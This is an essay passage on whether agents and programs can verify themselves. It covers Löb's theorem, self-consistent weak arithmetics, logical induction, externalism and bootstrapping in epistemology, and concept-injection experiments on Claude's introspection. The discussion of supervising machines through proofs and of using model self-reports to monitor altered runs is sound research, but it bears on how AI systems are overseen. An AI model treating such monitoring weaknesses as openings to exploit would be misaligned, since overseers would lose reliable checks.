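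Milawa's series of proof checkers avoids the obstacle in another way. The fidelity claim for each new checker concerns only what two checkers can prove, not whether those results are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't interfere. An agent could work similarly by requiring only that its successors act on proofs the original checker would accept. But the agent would then be bound to the original logic forever, and the belief that this logic is sound would have to come from its designers.

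*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a related idea to programs that modify their own language. Every proposed change must come with a proof, which a small trusted component called a gate checks before the change takes effect. In one example, a program changes the rule for evaluating lists that start with a number. Under the new rule, (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change because a proof shows that it preserves the existing behavior. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

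Amin's program can also modify a gate, but only through another gate one level higher. The chain of gates still depends on a kernel that the program doesn't replace. She writes that it is an open question which kinds of systems and gates are incompatible.

Some developers have replaced proof with testing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, scores the new versions on tasks and keeps a growing archive of them. This avoids Löb's theorem because the agent relies on scores instead of proofs, but good scores on the tested tasks don't guarantee correct behavior in other cases.

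Others doubt that the obstacle is a real problem. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent could hold a belief about its logic from outside that logic, without adding the belief as an axiom. One reader replied that the same proofs seem to work with or without the belief, unless it somehow changes how the agent acts. The reply is convincing, within limits. People do trust proofs they haven't seen, based on the prover's record, but an agent that did so would need a rule for when that record permits it to act, and applying that rule would no longer be deduction in T.

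### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Gödel's theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, so a theory with less can sometimes assert its own consistency safely. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, builds on a series of such theories that he began publishing in 1993. Each includes an axiom that amounts to "I am consistent":

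*There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence.*

An axiom can state that the theory containing it is consistent. It can refer to itself in this way for the same reason that a program can contain its own text. Anyone can add such an axiom to any theory, but adding it to a strong theory makes that theory inconsistent.

Willard avoids the contradiction by removing the guarantee that every two numbers have a product. His theories can still state that 6 × 8 = 48, using division, but they can't prove that x × y exists for every x and y. The loss matters because multiplication makes numbers grow very quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument relies on numbers large enough to code proofs about other proofs, and without guaranteed products his theories can't show that all of these numbers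 exist.

A theory's method of proof also affects how much arithmetic it can keep. Hilbert-style systems let a proof go from P and "if P then Q" to Q. A semantic tableau proof instead starts from the assumption that a statement is false and breaks the statement into parts until every possibility ends in a contradiction. The two methods prove the same theorems, but their proofs differ in length.

| What the theory can prove | Method of proof | Can it prove its own consistency? |
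|---|---|---|
| Every number has a successor | Hilbert-style | No, for any natural theory |
| Not even that every number has a successor | Hilbert-style | Some theories can |
| Every two numbers have a sum | Semantic tableau | Some theories can |
| Every two numbers have a product | Semantic tableau | Most cannot |

Small changes to a theory can remove these exceptions. Every statement of the form "P or not P" is already a theorem under the tableau method. Willard shows that adding all these statements as axioms makes Gödel's theorem apply again, even to a theory that doesn't guarantee that every two numbers have a product. The addition makes no new statement provable from the other axioms, but it shortens some proofs, and the claim "I am consistent" is about which proofs exist.

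These theories have weak arithmetic, but for any extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, Willard can construct one that proves versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number has this checkable property". However, they are a poor answer for the agent with a successor. A consistent theory may not be sound, since it can be free of contradictions and still prove false statements. Each theory also proves its own consistency only by having it as an axiom, and the reason to believe that axiom is Willard's proof, which he gives from outside the theory.

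Sergei Artemov found a different exception that keeps full arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can prove an infinite series of theorems, each showing that a larger part of Peano arithmetic doesn't lead to 0 = 1, and together the parts make up the whole. But it can't combine them into a single theorem. Willard notes that Artemov claimed only to have "somewhat" achieved the goal of a consistency proof.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

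In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing certainty with probability. They started from Alfred Tarski's related theorem that a consistent language of this strength can't define its own notion of truth, because it could then express "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

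Let ℙ assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about ℙ. The four researchers wanted ℙ to be right about its own values to any desired precision. For all fractions a and b,

$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{P}\big(a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\big)=1$$

If a sentence L means "ℙ gives L a probability below 1/2", then ℙ must give L a probability of exactly 1/2. If the probability were 0.3, ℙ would be certain that it lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain that L is true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it were 0.7, ℙ would be certain that L is false, so the probability would have to be 0. At 1/2, ℙ is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but it cannot be certain whether the value is slightly below 1/2. This uncertainty prevents the contradiction.

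A fixed-point theorem shows that such a ℙ exists but, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges, doesn't provide a way to compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows a second limitation, closer to the original problem, which is that ℙ can obey the principle above but can't give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys such a principle. Fallenstein and Soares add that the approach suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

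*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slow prover works in the background. For example, it might give a 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7, until somebody calculates the digit. The probabilities must not allow any efficient betting strategy to win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

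From this requirement Garrabrant and colleagues derive a property that they call self-trust. Let ℙₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Then, roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi\ \big|\ \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

The inductor assigns φ a probability of at least about 90% today, on the assumption that it will later assign φ a probability of more than 90%. This doesn't require information about which calculations will change its estimate. The result is much closer to what the agent needed because it covers conclusions that the inductor hasn't reached yet. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold because sentences like L could cause problems again with a sharp one.

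The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the theorem doesn't give a usable date by which it will be small. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the probabilities on any finite number of days leaves a logical inductor a logical inductor. Replacing its first million days of probabilities with nonsense would therefore leave the self-trust property intact. This means the property doesn't constrain the inductor's beliefs on any particular day, including the day it has to approve a successor. Their algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

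### Programs that predict or measure themselves

The results so far are about whether reasoning is sound. Other results limit what a program can determine about its behavior or its physical state. The best known is Henry Rice's theorem of 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

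Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program computes greatest common divisors. Suppose such an algorithm D existed. By the theorem, somebody could write a program that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D outputs yes, the program returns 0 for every input. If D outputs no, the program runs Euclid's algorithm. D is wrong about this program in both cases, so D doesn't exist.

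The physicist Wolpert proves similar results for physical devices in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*. He defines a computer broadly, as any physical arrangement that has inputs and whose outputs people interpret as a question and an answer. His limits don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and they would apply even to an infinitely fast computer. One result is that no computer can correctly predict every physical system outside it before the predicted events happen.

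Another is that no computer is predictable to itself. Wolpert calls a computer's output predictable if, for every yes-or-no question about it, there is an input that leads to the right answer. Take the question "Will your answer be no?" and write A for the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The right answer is 1 − A, so an input that leads to the right answer would have to produce

$$A=1-A$$

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this, so no suitable input exists. That remains true although Wolpert's definition accepts a right answer even if the computer misidentifies the question.

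The theorem rules out a computer that can answer *every* question about its output, but some such questions are easy. A computer asked "Will your answer be yes?" is right whether it answers yes or no. The proof doesn't apply to a processor that reports whether its adder works, because the report doesn't normally change the adder. It would apply if an engineer wired the report to a switch that broke the adder after "yes" and repaired it after "no".

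In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that an observer that is part of a larger system can't distinguish all the present states of that system. This is because the observer has to record its findings in its own state, and different states of the whole system can include the same observer state.

Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and its self-test writes its finding into 4 of them. The machine has 1,024 possible states, but the finding can take only 16 values, so at least one finding must be compatible with 64 or more states. The test could read the other 6 bits in stages, but the first ones it read may have changed by the time it finishes. A separate device with enough memory could record all 10 bits at once.

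Quines don't contradict Breuer's result, because a quine reproduces one fixed text that its designer arranged. The result also leaves most practical questions open. A program can detect a change to its code without knowing its exact physical state, as long as the change affects what the self-test finds.

### From all programs to one program

People sometimes draw much broader conclusions from these theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a June preprint, argues that nobody can build a machine that is both generally intelligent and verifiably safe in a lasting way. It starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, because safety is a property of what a program does. For machines that modify themselves, the paper applies the theorem again to the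 property of remaining safe after a modification.

The theorems are correct, but they don't prove the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't follow that there is a program whose safety nobody can prove, and designers usually have to verify only the program they intend to use. For example, each step of Euclid's algorithm leaves the common divisors unchanged, and the remainders keep getting smaller, so the process ends. This proves the divisor program correct for every input, although no algorithm can decide which programs compute greatest common divisors.

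A designer can also make a program easy to verify. For example, a machine could run any program a user gives it, but pass every output through a filter that replaces numbers above 100 with 100. No algorithm can predict in general what the user's program will compute. But proving that the machine never outputs more than 100 takes one step, because the proof depends only on the filter. The machine could rewrite everything except the filter, and so compute new functions indefinitely, and the proof would still hold.

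Gumbau Mezquita anticipates part of this reply, accepting that people can verify one fixed system at one moment and describing filters and proof-carrying changes as sacrifices because they restrict what the machine can do or become. But then the conclusion depends mainly on what counts as general intelligence. The machine with the filter can still answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer. If being unable to output 101 means it isn't general, then no machine with a guaranteed limit on its behavior is general, and no theorem is needed to show that a general machine can't be guaranteed safe.

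The paper's point about finite machines is stronger. A real computer has only finitely many states, so in principle people could check it by going through them all. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper adds that no known method is fast enough in the worst case. Proofs can often avoid checking each state separately by covering many at once, as the proof about the filter does. But some programs have no short proof, and a designer who needs a guarantee has to avoid writing them.

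Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second machine can't supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one too, and would need its own supervisor. This would be true if the supervisor had to work out for itself whether each action is safe. But if the first machine has to supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, and a program as small as Milawa's first proof checker can do that.

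### Trusting a logic and trusting a machine

Even if the Löbian obstacle were completely solved, and an agent could prove that everything its theory T proves is true, the agent would still have to establish that the machine it runs on follows T. Its argument for a successor starts from the successor's source code and concludes that the successor would act only on valid proofs. A defective processor core that sometimes reports an invalid proof as valid would make that conclusion false without making any theorem of T false.

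The invented proof checker that accepted the step from "A or B" to B could also run on a perfect processor, and it would still print false theorems. Testing the hardware wouldn't reveal the mistake, just as checking the logic wouldn't reveal the defective core. Logical induction's self-trust theorem doesn't cover hardware faults either, because ℙₙ is defined as what the algorithm would calculate. If a chip corrupts the calculation, the resulting number isn't ℙₙ, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

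Fallenstein and Soares leave room for this in their formula for the value of a successor. It includes a probability that the successor's behavior will not follow its program at all, for instance because something in the environment interferes with the machine. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, that T proves a value of at least 0.8 if the successor runs as designed, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it doesn't. The guaranteed value is then

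$$0.999\times 0.8+0.001\times 0=0.7992$$

If the chance of failure were 1 in 10, the guarantee would fall to 0.72. T can prove this arithmetic, but no axiom about numbers or proofs determines how often a particular processor fails, which engineers estimate by testing processors.

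## A thinker moved to another world without noticing

Engineers can test how often a processor fails, but that doesn't show what a program's symbols stand for or whether the program is running where its designer intended. Philosophers have asked similar questions about people. In 1981, Hilary Putnam argued that people can rule out having always been brains in vats just by thinking about what their words mean.

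In one thought experiment, a computer stimulates the nerves of a brain in a vat of nutrients exactly as a body would, so the brain seems to see trees and to have hands. Skeptics argue that if you know you have hands, you know you aren't a brain in a vat. But you don't know you aren't one, they say, since everything would seem the same to you if you were, so you don't know that you have hands. This applies the argument about two situations with one record to people.

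Putnam rejected the skeptic's assumption that the brain in the vat has the same thoughts as a person with a body, but that more of the brain's thoughts are false.

### What "vat" means to a brain in a vat

Putnam had already argued that people's surroundings help determine what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes his best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar lives on Earth, his exact double lives on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, although nothing in their heads is different. The view that surroundings also help determine the content of people's thoughts is called content externalism.

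The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) mentions a real example. British speakers call "chicory" what Americans call "endive", and vice versa. A Briton and an American who can't tell the two salad leaves apart may have the same picture in mind when they say "chicory" and still refer to different plants.

In Putnam's version of the vat story, the brain has been in the vat all its life, and the machinery came into existence by pure coincidence, so nobody who had ever seen a tree built it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

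1. A word can refer to a kind of thing only if its user has had some causal contact with that kind of thing, or with other things that would let the user describe it. The contact can be indirect, through other speakers.
2. The brain has had no such contact with brains or vats. Its own vat keeps it alive but has nothing to do with when it uses the word "vat".
3. Its word "vat" therefore doesn't refer to vats. If it refers to anything, it may refer to the part of the computer's program that produces experiences of seeing a vat. Call that part a vat\*, and the corresponding part for brains a brain\*.
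4. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is true only if it is a brain\* in a vat\*.
5. It is a real brain and not part of a program, so the thought is false.
6. A person with a body who thinks "I am a brain in a vat" also thinks something false.

The thought is therefore false in both cases. Putnam compared it to "I do not exist", which nobody can truthfully say, though it takes longer to see why with the vat.

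### A program that has only ever run in a simulator

Suppose an engineer has written a program to control a valve in a chemical plant but has only run it in a simulator. The program opens and closes a simulated valve, reads a simulated thermometer, and prints "I am running as designed".

By Putnam's reasoning, the program's word "valve" refers to the simulated valve, because that is the only valve it has had contact with. "The valve is open" is true whenever the simulated valve is open. "I am running as designed" is true as long as the simulated machine behaves the way it always has. "I am running in a simulator" is false, because the program's word "simulator" could refer only to something inside the simulation.

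However, the program differs from Putnam's brain in a vat because an engineer chose the program's words. People who have never seen an elm can talk about elms if they learned the word from people who have. Similarly, the program's word "valve" may refer to real valves because the engineer's does. Putnam stipulated that the vat arose by coincidence to exclude this kind of link. If the program's words mean what the engineer's mean, and the design called for a real plant, "I am running as designed" is false. Putnam's reasoning is stronger for a program that developed its own symbols from simulated data.

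The engineer learns nothing about the plant in either case. If "valve" refers to real valves, the program prints a false line and cannot detect the mistake. If it refers to the simulated valve, the line is true, but only of the simulation.

### Which language the thinker speaks

Putnam's argument shows that a certain sentence is false. To get from there to "I am not a brain in a vat", the thinker needs another premise:

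*My sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am a brain in a vat.*

Whether this premise holds depends on the speaker's language, even though it only removes the quotation marks. In the language of the lifelong brain, the sentence is true if and only if the speaker is a brain\* in a vat\*. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that people who don't know whether they are brains in vats don't know which language they are speaking either, so they aren't entitled to the premise.

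David Christensen replied that removing the quotation marks is a valid step in both languages, and that people can speak a language without knowing which one it is. A related objection is that if Putnam were right, people couldn't know the meanings of their own words. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, calls this response widespread and argues that it is mistaken.

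Christensen's reply is convincing, but it causes trouble elsewhere. A shorter version of Putnam's argument shows why:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. Therefore, I am not a brain in a vat.

If line 2 is safe because it holds in whatever language the thinker speaks, then it would also hold if the thinker were a brain in a vat, and the thinker has no reason to accept line 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Ebbs concludes that the argument works only for people who keep their ordinary beliefs about brains, vats and language while they consider it. Putnam would probably have agreed, since he complained that the skeptic's picture of computers and nerve impulses is "simply stolen" from our picture of the world. This is a good answer to a skeptic, but a program can't use the argument to check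 its information about its own history, because it needs that information for the premises.

Thomas Nagel thought that the skeptic could replace "perhaps I am a brain in a vat" with "perhaps I lack the concepts I would need to think the truth about what I am". Ebbs replies that this makes no sense for an externalist. People who learn Danish or Chinese gain new concepts, but speakers of those languages live in the same world as the learners and talk about the same kinds of things. Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright answer that the skeptic needs only very general concepts to worry that there are facts we can't refer to which would matter enormously to us if we knew them. The example of the program in the simulator supports their answer, because on Putnam's account the program has no word for the real plant, which is what matters to its designer.

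### Someone who entered the vat last night

Putnam's argument doesn't cover a person whose brain somebody moved to a vat last night. That person has spent years among real trees, people and containers, and their words for these things don't lose their meanings overnight.

| Who thinks "I am a brain in a vat" | What "vat" refers to | The thought is |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a body | Vats | False |
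| A brain that has always been in a vat | Part of the computer's program, if anything | False |
| A brain that entered the vat last night | Vats | True |

Putnam and others reply that doctors can't yet keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it a convincing world. This is a good reason to dismiss the possibility, but it is a fact about medicine and has nothing to do with meaning. Christensen thinks the recent move leaves the skeptic with a problem as powerful as Putnam's original one.

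For a program, the recent move is the more realistic case. An engineer can copy the program from the plant to a simulator in seconds, and the copied program's word "valve" still refers to the real valve. When it then prints "the valve is open", the statement may be false, but neither the program's vocabulary nor the state of technology is a reason to doubt it.

### Slow switching

If the person stays in the new surroundings long enough, their words may change in meaning. Tyler Burge described such a case in 1988. Somebody moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first he is wrong when he points at a glass of XYZ and says "that's water". But as he drinks XYZ every day and talks about it with his neighbors, his word "water" gradually comes to refer to it. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar doesn't notice the move or the change in what he means.

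Paul Boghossian's *Content and self-knowledge* (1989) argues that if a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, people can't know their own minds. Inspecting a coin, for example, doesn't reveal who owned it last year, and inspecting a thought doesn't seem to reveal which liquid its owner grew up with. Boghossian supports the conclusion with an argument about memory. Suppose that before the switch Oscar thinks that water is wet, and consider what he knows about this thought later:

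1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows later whatever he knew before.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. Later, he does not know that he was thinking about H₂O. (He would call both liquids "water" and can't tell them apart.)
4. Therefore, he did not know it at the time either.

Burge replied to the general worry by pointing to judgments he calls self-verifying, such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nobody can make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, so making it makes it true. Whatever gives "water" its meaning in the thought gives it the same meaning in the judgment about the thought. On Earth, both concern H₂O, and after the switch both concern XYZ.

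A program can produce a line with a similar guarantee, such as "This line contains the word *valve*". The line is true whenever the program prints it, whether in the plant or in a simulator, so it provides no information about where the program is running or which valve the word refers to.

Burge's judgments have a similar limit. They cover only what a person is thinking at that moment. "Thinking" here includes merely entertaining an idea, so they don't show that Oscar believes water is wet. They also don't show that he is thinking about H₂O and not XYZ. Many externalists accept that Oscar can't know this without investigating his surroundings, but say he can still know what he is thinking. Others ask why a judgment should count as knowledge just because it is guaranteed to be true, since a lucky guess at a theorem is also bound to be true. Parent (2024), in *Supplement to Externalism and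 Self-Knowledge*, mentions the suggestion that the thinker must also be aware that the judgment is self-verifying.

Burge's reply is persuasive about people, who rarely need to make this comparison to know their own thoughts in everyday life. It doesn't help much with a self-test, because a program has to make this kind of comparison to check whether its states mean what the designer meant.

### What Oscar remembers

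Philosophers have attacked each premise of Boghossian's argument about memory. Brueckner rejects the claim that people lose knowledge only by forgetting. For example, a driver who knows that she has seen a barn may lose that knowledge when she enters a district full of fake barn fronts, even though her memory is intact. Being moved between planets without noticing might destroy knowledge in the same way.

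Another reply is that Oscar's memories change their meaning along with his words. If he learned on Earth that people can drown in water, he now remembers that people can drown in XYZ. Peter Ludlow, who defended this view in the 1990s, pointed out that the new belief is just as useful, because XYZ is just as dangerous. But some true memories become false. For example, when Oscar says that he loved water as a child, he now claims to have loved XYZ, which he had never tasted at that age.

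Burge holds instead that memory normally preserves the original content, so Oscar still knows what he thought before the switch, even if he can't distinguish that thought from one about XYZ. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides have ignored the scientific study of memory and uses it to propose a reply to Boghossian.

The disagreement matters because it affects whether a person can correctly combine old and new information when reasoning. In one of Boghossian's examples, Peter once saw the singer Pavarotti swimming in a lake. After being switched to Twin Earth, he hears Twin Pavarotti sing and concludes that the singer he heard once swam in that lake. If "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each premise, the argument is invalid and Peter can't tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*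 explains that some externalists answer that the name refers to Twin Pavarotti throughout. The argument is then valid, but it relies on a false memory.

Programs can make the same mistake. Suppose a program's log for March contains the line "pump 2 serviced". In April a technician swaps two cables, so the signals labelled "pump 2" now come from another pump. In May these signals show strong vibration, and the program concludes that a recently serviced pump is vibrating. It gives the technician this same wrong report whichever pump "pump 2" in the March line now refers to. If it still refers to the original pump, the line is true but the inference is invalid, and if it now refers to the other pump, the inference is valid but the line is false.

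Some philosophers hold that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, and that slow switching isn't one of them because almost no one needs to worry about being secretly moved to another planet. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary self-knowledge, but it works less well for a program, because technicians do swap cables and operators do move programs between machines.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

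Externalism also leads to the opposite worry, that people could know too much. Michael McKinsey pointed out in 1991 that an externalist seems able to reason like this:

1. I am thinking about water.
2. Nobody could think about water unless there were water, or at least other people who had the concept.
3. Therefore, there is water, or there are other people.

If the thinker knows the first premise by introspection and the second by philosophy, they can learn a fact about the outside world without investigating it. Some externalists deny that philosophy alone can establish the second premise, because a chemist on a dry planet might arrive at the concept by theorizing about hydrogen and oxygen. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept both premises for the sake of argument but deny that the reasons for them support the conclusion. In their view, the thinker already assumed a suitable environment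 when accepting the first premise.

Philosophers who study self-trust face a similar problem. William Alston used the term epistemic circularity for arguments that support the reliability of a source with information from that source. For example, I might list occasions on which I seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, and conclude that my eyesight is reliable. This argument is epistemically circular because I used my eyes to find out that the cups were there, although it isn't circular in the usual sense of having its conclusion among its premises.

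Alston argued in 1986 that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable, because people can gain justified beliefs from their senses without first proving that their senses work. He also recognized that such arguments don't separate good sources from bad ones, since a fortune teller could use a crystal ball to confirm everything it had shown.

Jonathan Vogel gave a striking example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without having any evidence that it works, though in fact it does. She looks at it and reasons as follows:

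1. The gauge reads "full", so the tank is full.
2. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time.
3. It has been right every time I have looked, so it is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, which is roughly the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's gauge works, so on this theory she knows that the tank is full. She also knows what the gauge reads. The remaining steps are ordinary deduction and generalization, yet she has obviously not tested the gauge.

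Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem, which he calls the problem of easy knowledge, affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before its user knows the source is reliable. In his example, a father and son see a table that looks red. The son asks whether it might be a white table under red light. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red light on it. His answer follows logically, but it shouldn't reassure the son.

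### Three ways to respond

One response is to deny that bootstrapping gives any support to its conclusion, even if each step looks harmless. Davies and Wright's reply to McKinsey suggests that it gives none because Roxanne already relied on the gauge when she accepted that the tank was full. This explanation is right about Roxanne, but if it requires people to know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, it leads back to the regress of checks.

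Other philosophers hold that people may trust their basic faculties by default. Wright holds that people may rely on some assumptions without evidence as long as they have no reason to doubt them, and Alston later defended continued reliance on the senses as practically rational. Default trust stops the regress, but permission to trust a gauge isn't evidence that the gauge works, so it doesn't justify Roxanne's conclusion. It is also a weak policy for processors, since engineers already know that some are defective.

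A third proposal is to count something as a test only if it could have failed. Roxanne compares the gauge with a belief she got from the gauge, so the two agree whether or not the gauge works. Her comparison provides no evidence, however often she repeats it, just as a self-test provides none if a jammed comparison circuit always makes it pass. If she instead puts 20 litres into an empty 40-litre tank and checks that the gauge reads half full, most broken gauges will fail.

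This is the most useful response for self-tests, because it distinguishes a program that recomputes an answer by another method from one that compares an answer with itself. It also explains why some internal checks have value. Roxanne would become suspicious if the gauge still read "full" after 500 kilometres, because the distance comes from another instrument. But nobody can check all their faculties without relying on any of them, to find out how often they would agree if they were all wrong, so some default trust seems unavoidable.

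### Bridge hypotheses

A test that could fail is useful to a reasoner only if the reasoner can consider that it may itself be at fault. The writer Rob Bensinger argues that a common theoretical model of intelligent agents doesn't allow for this. In the model, which builds on work by Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter, the agent and its environment are two separate programs that take turns sending each other symbols. The agent considers many hypotheses about the environment and gives more weight to those that predicted its inputs correctly.

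For example, an agent might start with four hypotheses at 25% each. It sends a 1 and receives a 1, which two of the hypotheses had ruled out, so the other two rise to 50% each. Every hypothesis has the same form. It assigns a probability to the next input, based on the inputs and outputs so far:

$$h(\text{next input}\mid\text{inputs and outputs so far})$$

Suppose somebody opens the machine and changes a stored value from 50% to 5%. The agent continues from 5%. None of its hypotheses includes a change to its memory, because they describe only what it will receive next. The closest it can come to "a falling anvil will destroy my processor" is "from now on I will receive only zeros". But in that hypothesis the agent survives and keeps calculating correctly.

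Bensinger calls such agents Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. They lack bridge hypotheses, which link an agent's experiences and thoughts to physical states of the machine that produces them. A robot with a camera might have the hypothesis "I see green when the sensor on my left side receives green light". From this it can infer that it will see nothing if the sensor breaks. If it also has hypotheses about the chips that store its beliefs and goals, it can infer that overheating a chip might change what it believes or tries to do.

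An agent without bridge hypotheses can still learn to avoid some dangers. If its pictures went dark once when it approached a furnace and returned when it backed away, it can learn the pattern. But it can't learn from its own destruction, because no agent would be left to learn. Its programmers could tell it to avoid furnaces, but they would have to think of every danger in advance. A robot with a good bridge hypothesis could infer that an unfamiliar acid or a strong magnet might damage its memory.

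The robot doesn't need a complete description of itself for this. A rough idea of which of its parts does what is enough for many purposes. Bensinger thinks nobody yet knows how to give a machine a suitable range of bridge hypotheses and sensible starting probabilities for them. No short rule will do, because the relation between physical states and experiences is complicated in any real machine, as in people.

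A robot that can represent damage to itself may still fail to detect it. Suppose the robot has learned that its processor makes many mistakes above 90 degrees, and its thermometer shows 95. It can then give less weight to its recent conclusions, whereas a Cartesian agent can't treat heat as a reason to doubt its own. But the same heat may have corrupted the thermometer reading, the calculation or the bridge hypothesis. A bridge hypothesis can also become false without any damage. If an engineer copied the robot's program into a simulator last night, the program would still contain the hypothesis that a camera on its left side produces its pictures.

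## Language models asked whether their processing was altered

A language model can produce sentences that look like bridge hypotheses because it learned from a great deal of human writing about neural networks. It is harder to establish whether such a sentence depends on anything happening inside the model at the time.

A language model predicts the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. It contains billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to calculate other numbers, called activations, for each token. Dozens of layers update the activations in turn. The weights correspond roughly to a program's code, and the activations to the intermediate results of one run.

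A model asked how it works may answer that it is a transformer, the usual type of network for language models. The answer is true, but the model could have learned it from its training text and would probably give it even if half its activations were wrong. The same applies to "I don't notice anything unusual". Without further evidence, neither answer shows that the model has checked its own processing, just as a program can print "self-test passed" without running a test.

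### Adding a known pattern

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its activations by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. Anthropic announced such an experiment on its Claude models in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the details.

The method, called concept injection, starts by finding a pattern for a word such as "bread". The researcher records the activations at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for the same request with other words. The difference is called a concept vector, v. While the model is processing a different text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its activations h:

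$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

Suppose a layer had only three activations per token instead of thousands. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) for bread and (1, 2, 1) on average, v is the difference, (1, 3, 0). Injecting v with a strength α of 2 changes (4, 0, 2) to (6, 6, 2).

Lindsey told the models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in some trials. The models then had to say whether they detected one and what it was about. The question was the same with and without an injection, so the models could not infer the right answer from its wording.

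A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and named the right concept coherently. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one trial, for example, the model denied any injection, described a state that felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes.

### What a 20% detection rate is worth

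Lindsey tested nine Claude models using 50 randomly chosen words. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

Most injections therefore went unreported. In one case, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This answer reported no injection, although the injection had clearly affected it. Very strong injections often made the output incoherent.

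The results also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

When a model is asked whether its processing was altered, a yes can be much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose researchers alter half of all runs, and the model says yes in 20% of the altered runs and in none of the others. A yes then shows that the run was altered, while a no lowers the probability of an alteration only from 50% to 44%.

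Even a yes is weak evidence if alterations are rare. A model that gives false alarms 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials. If 1 run in 1,000 is altered, then in 100,000 runs such a model would answer yes for 20 of the 100 altered runs and about 3,000 of the unaltered ones, so only about 1 yes in 150 would be right. Using these answers to monitor a working system would require far more than 100 trials without an injection.

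### A tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model say yes to any question, perhaps by making it less certain. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. Vectors of random numbers had to be much stronger than vectors representing concepts to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

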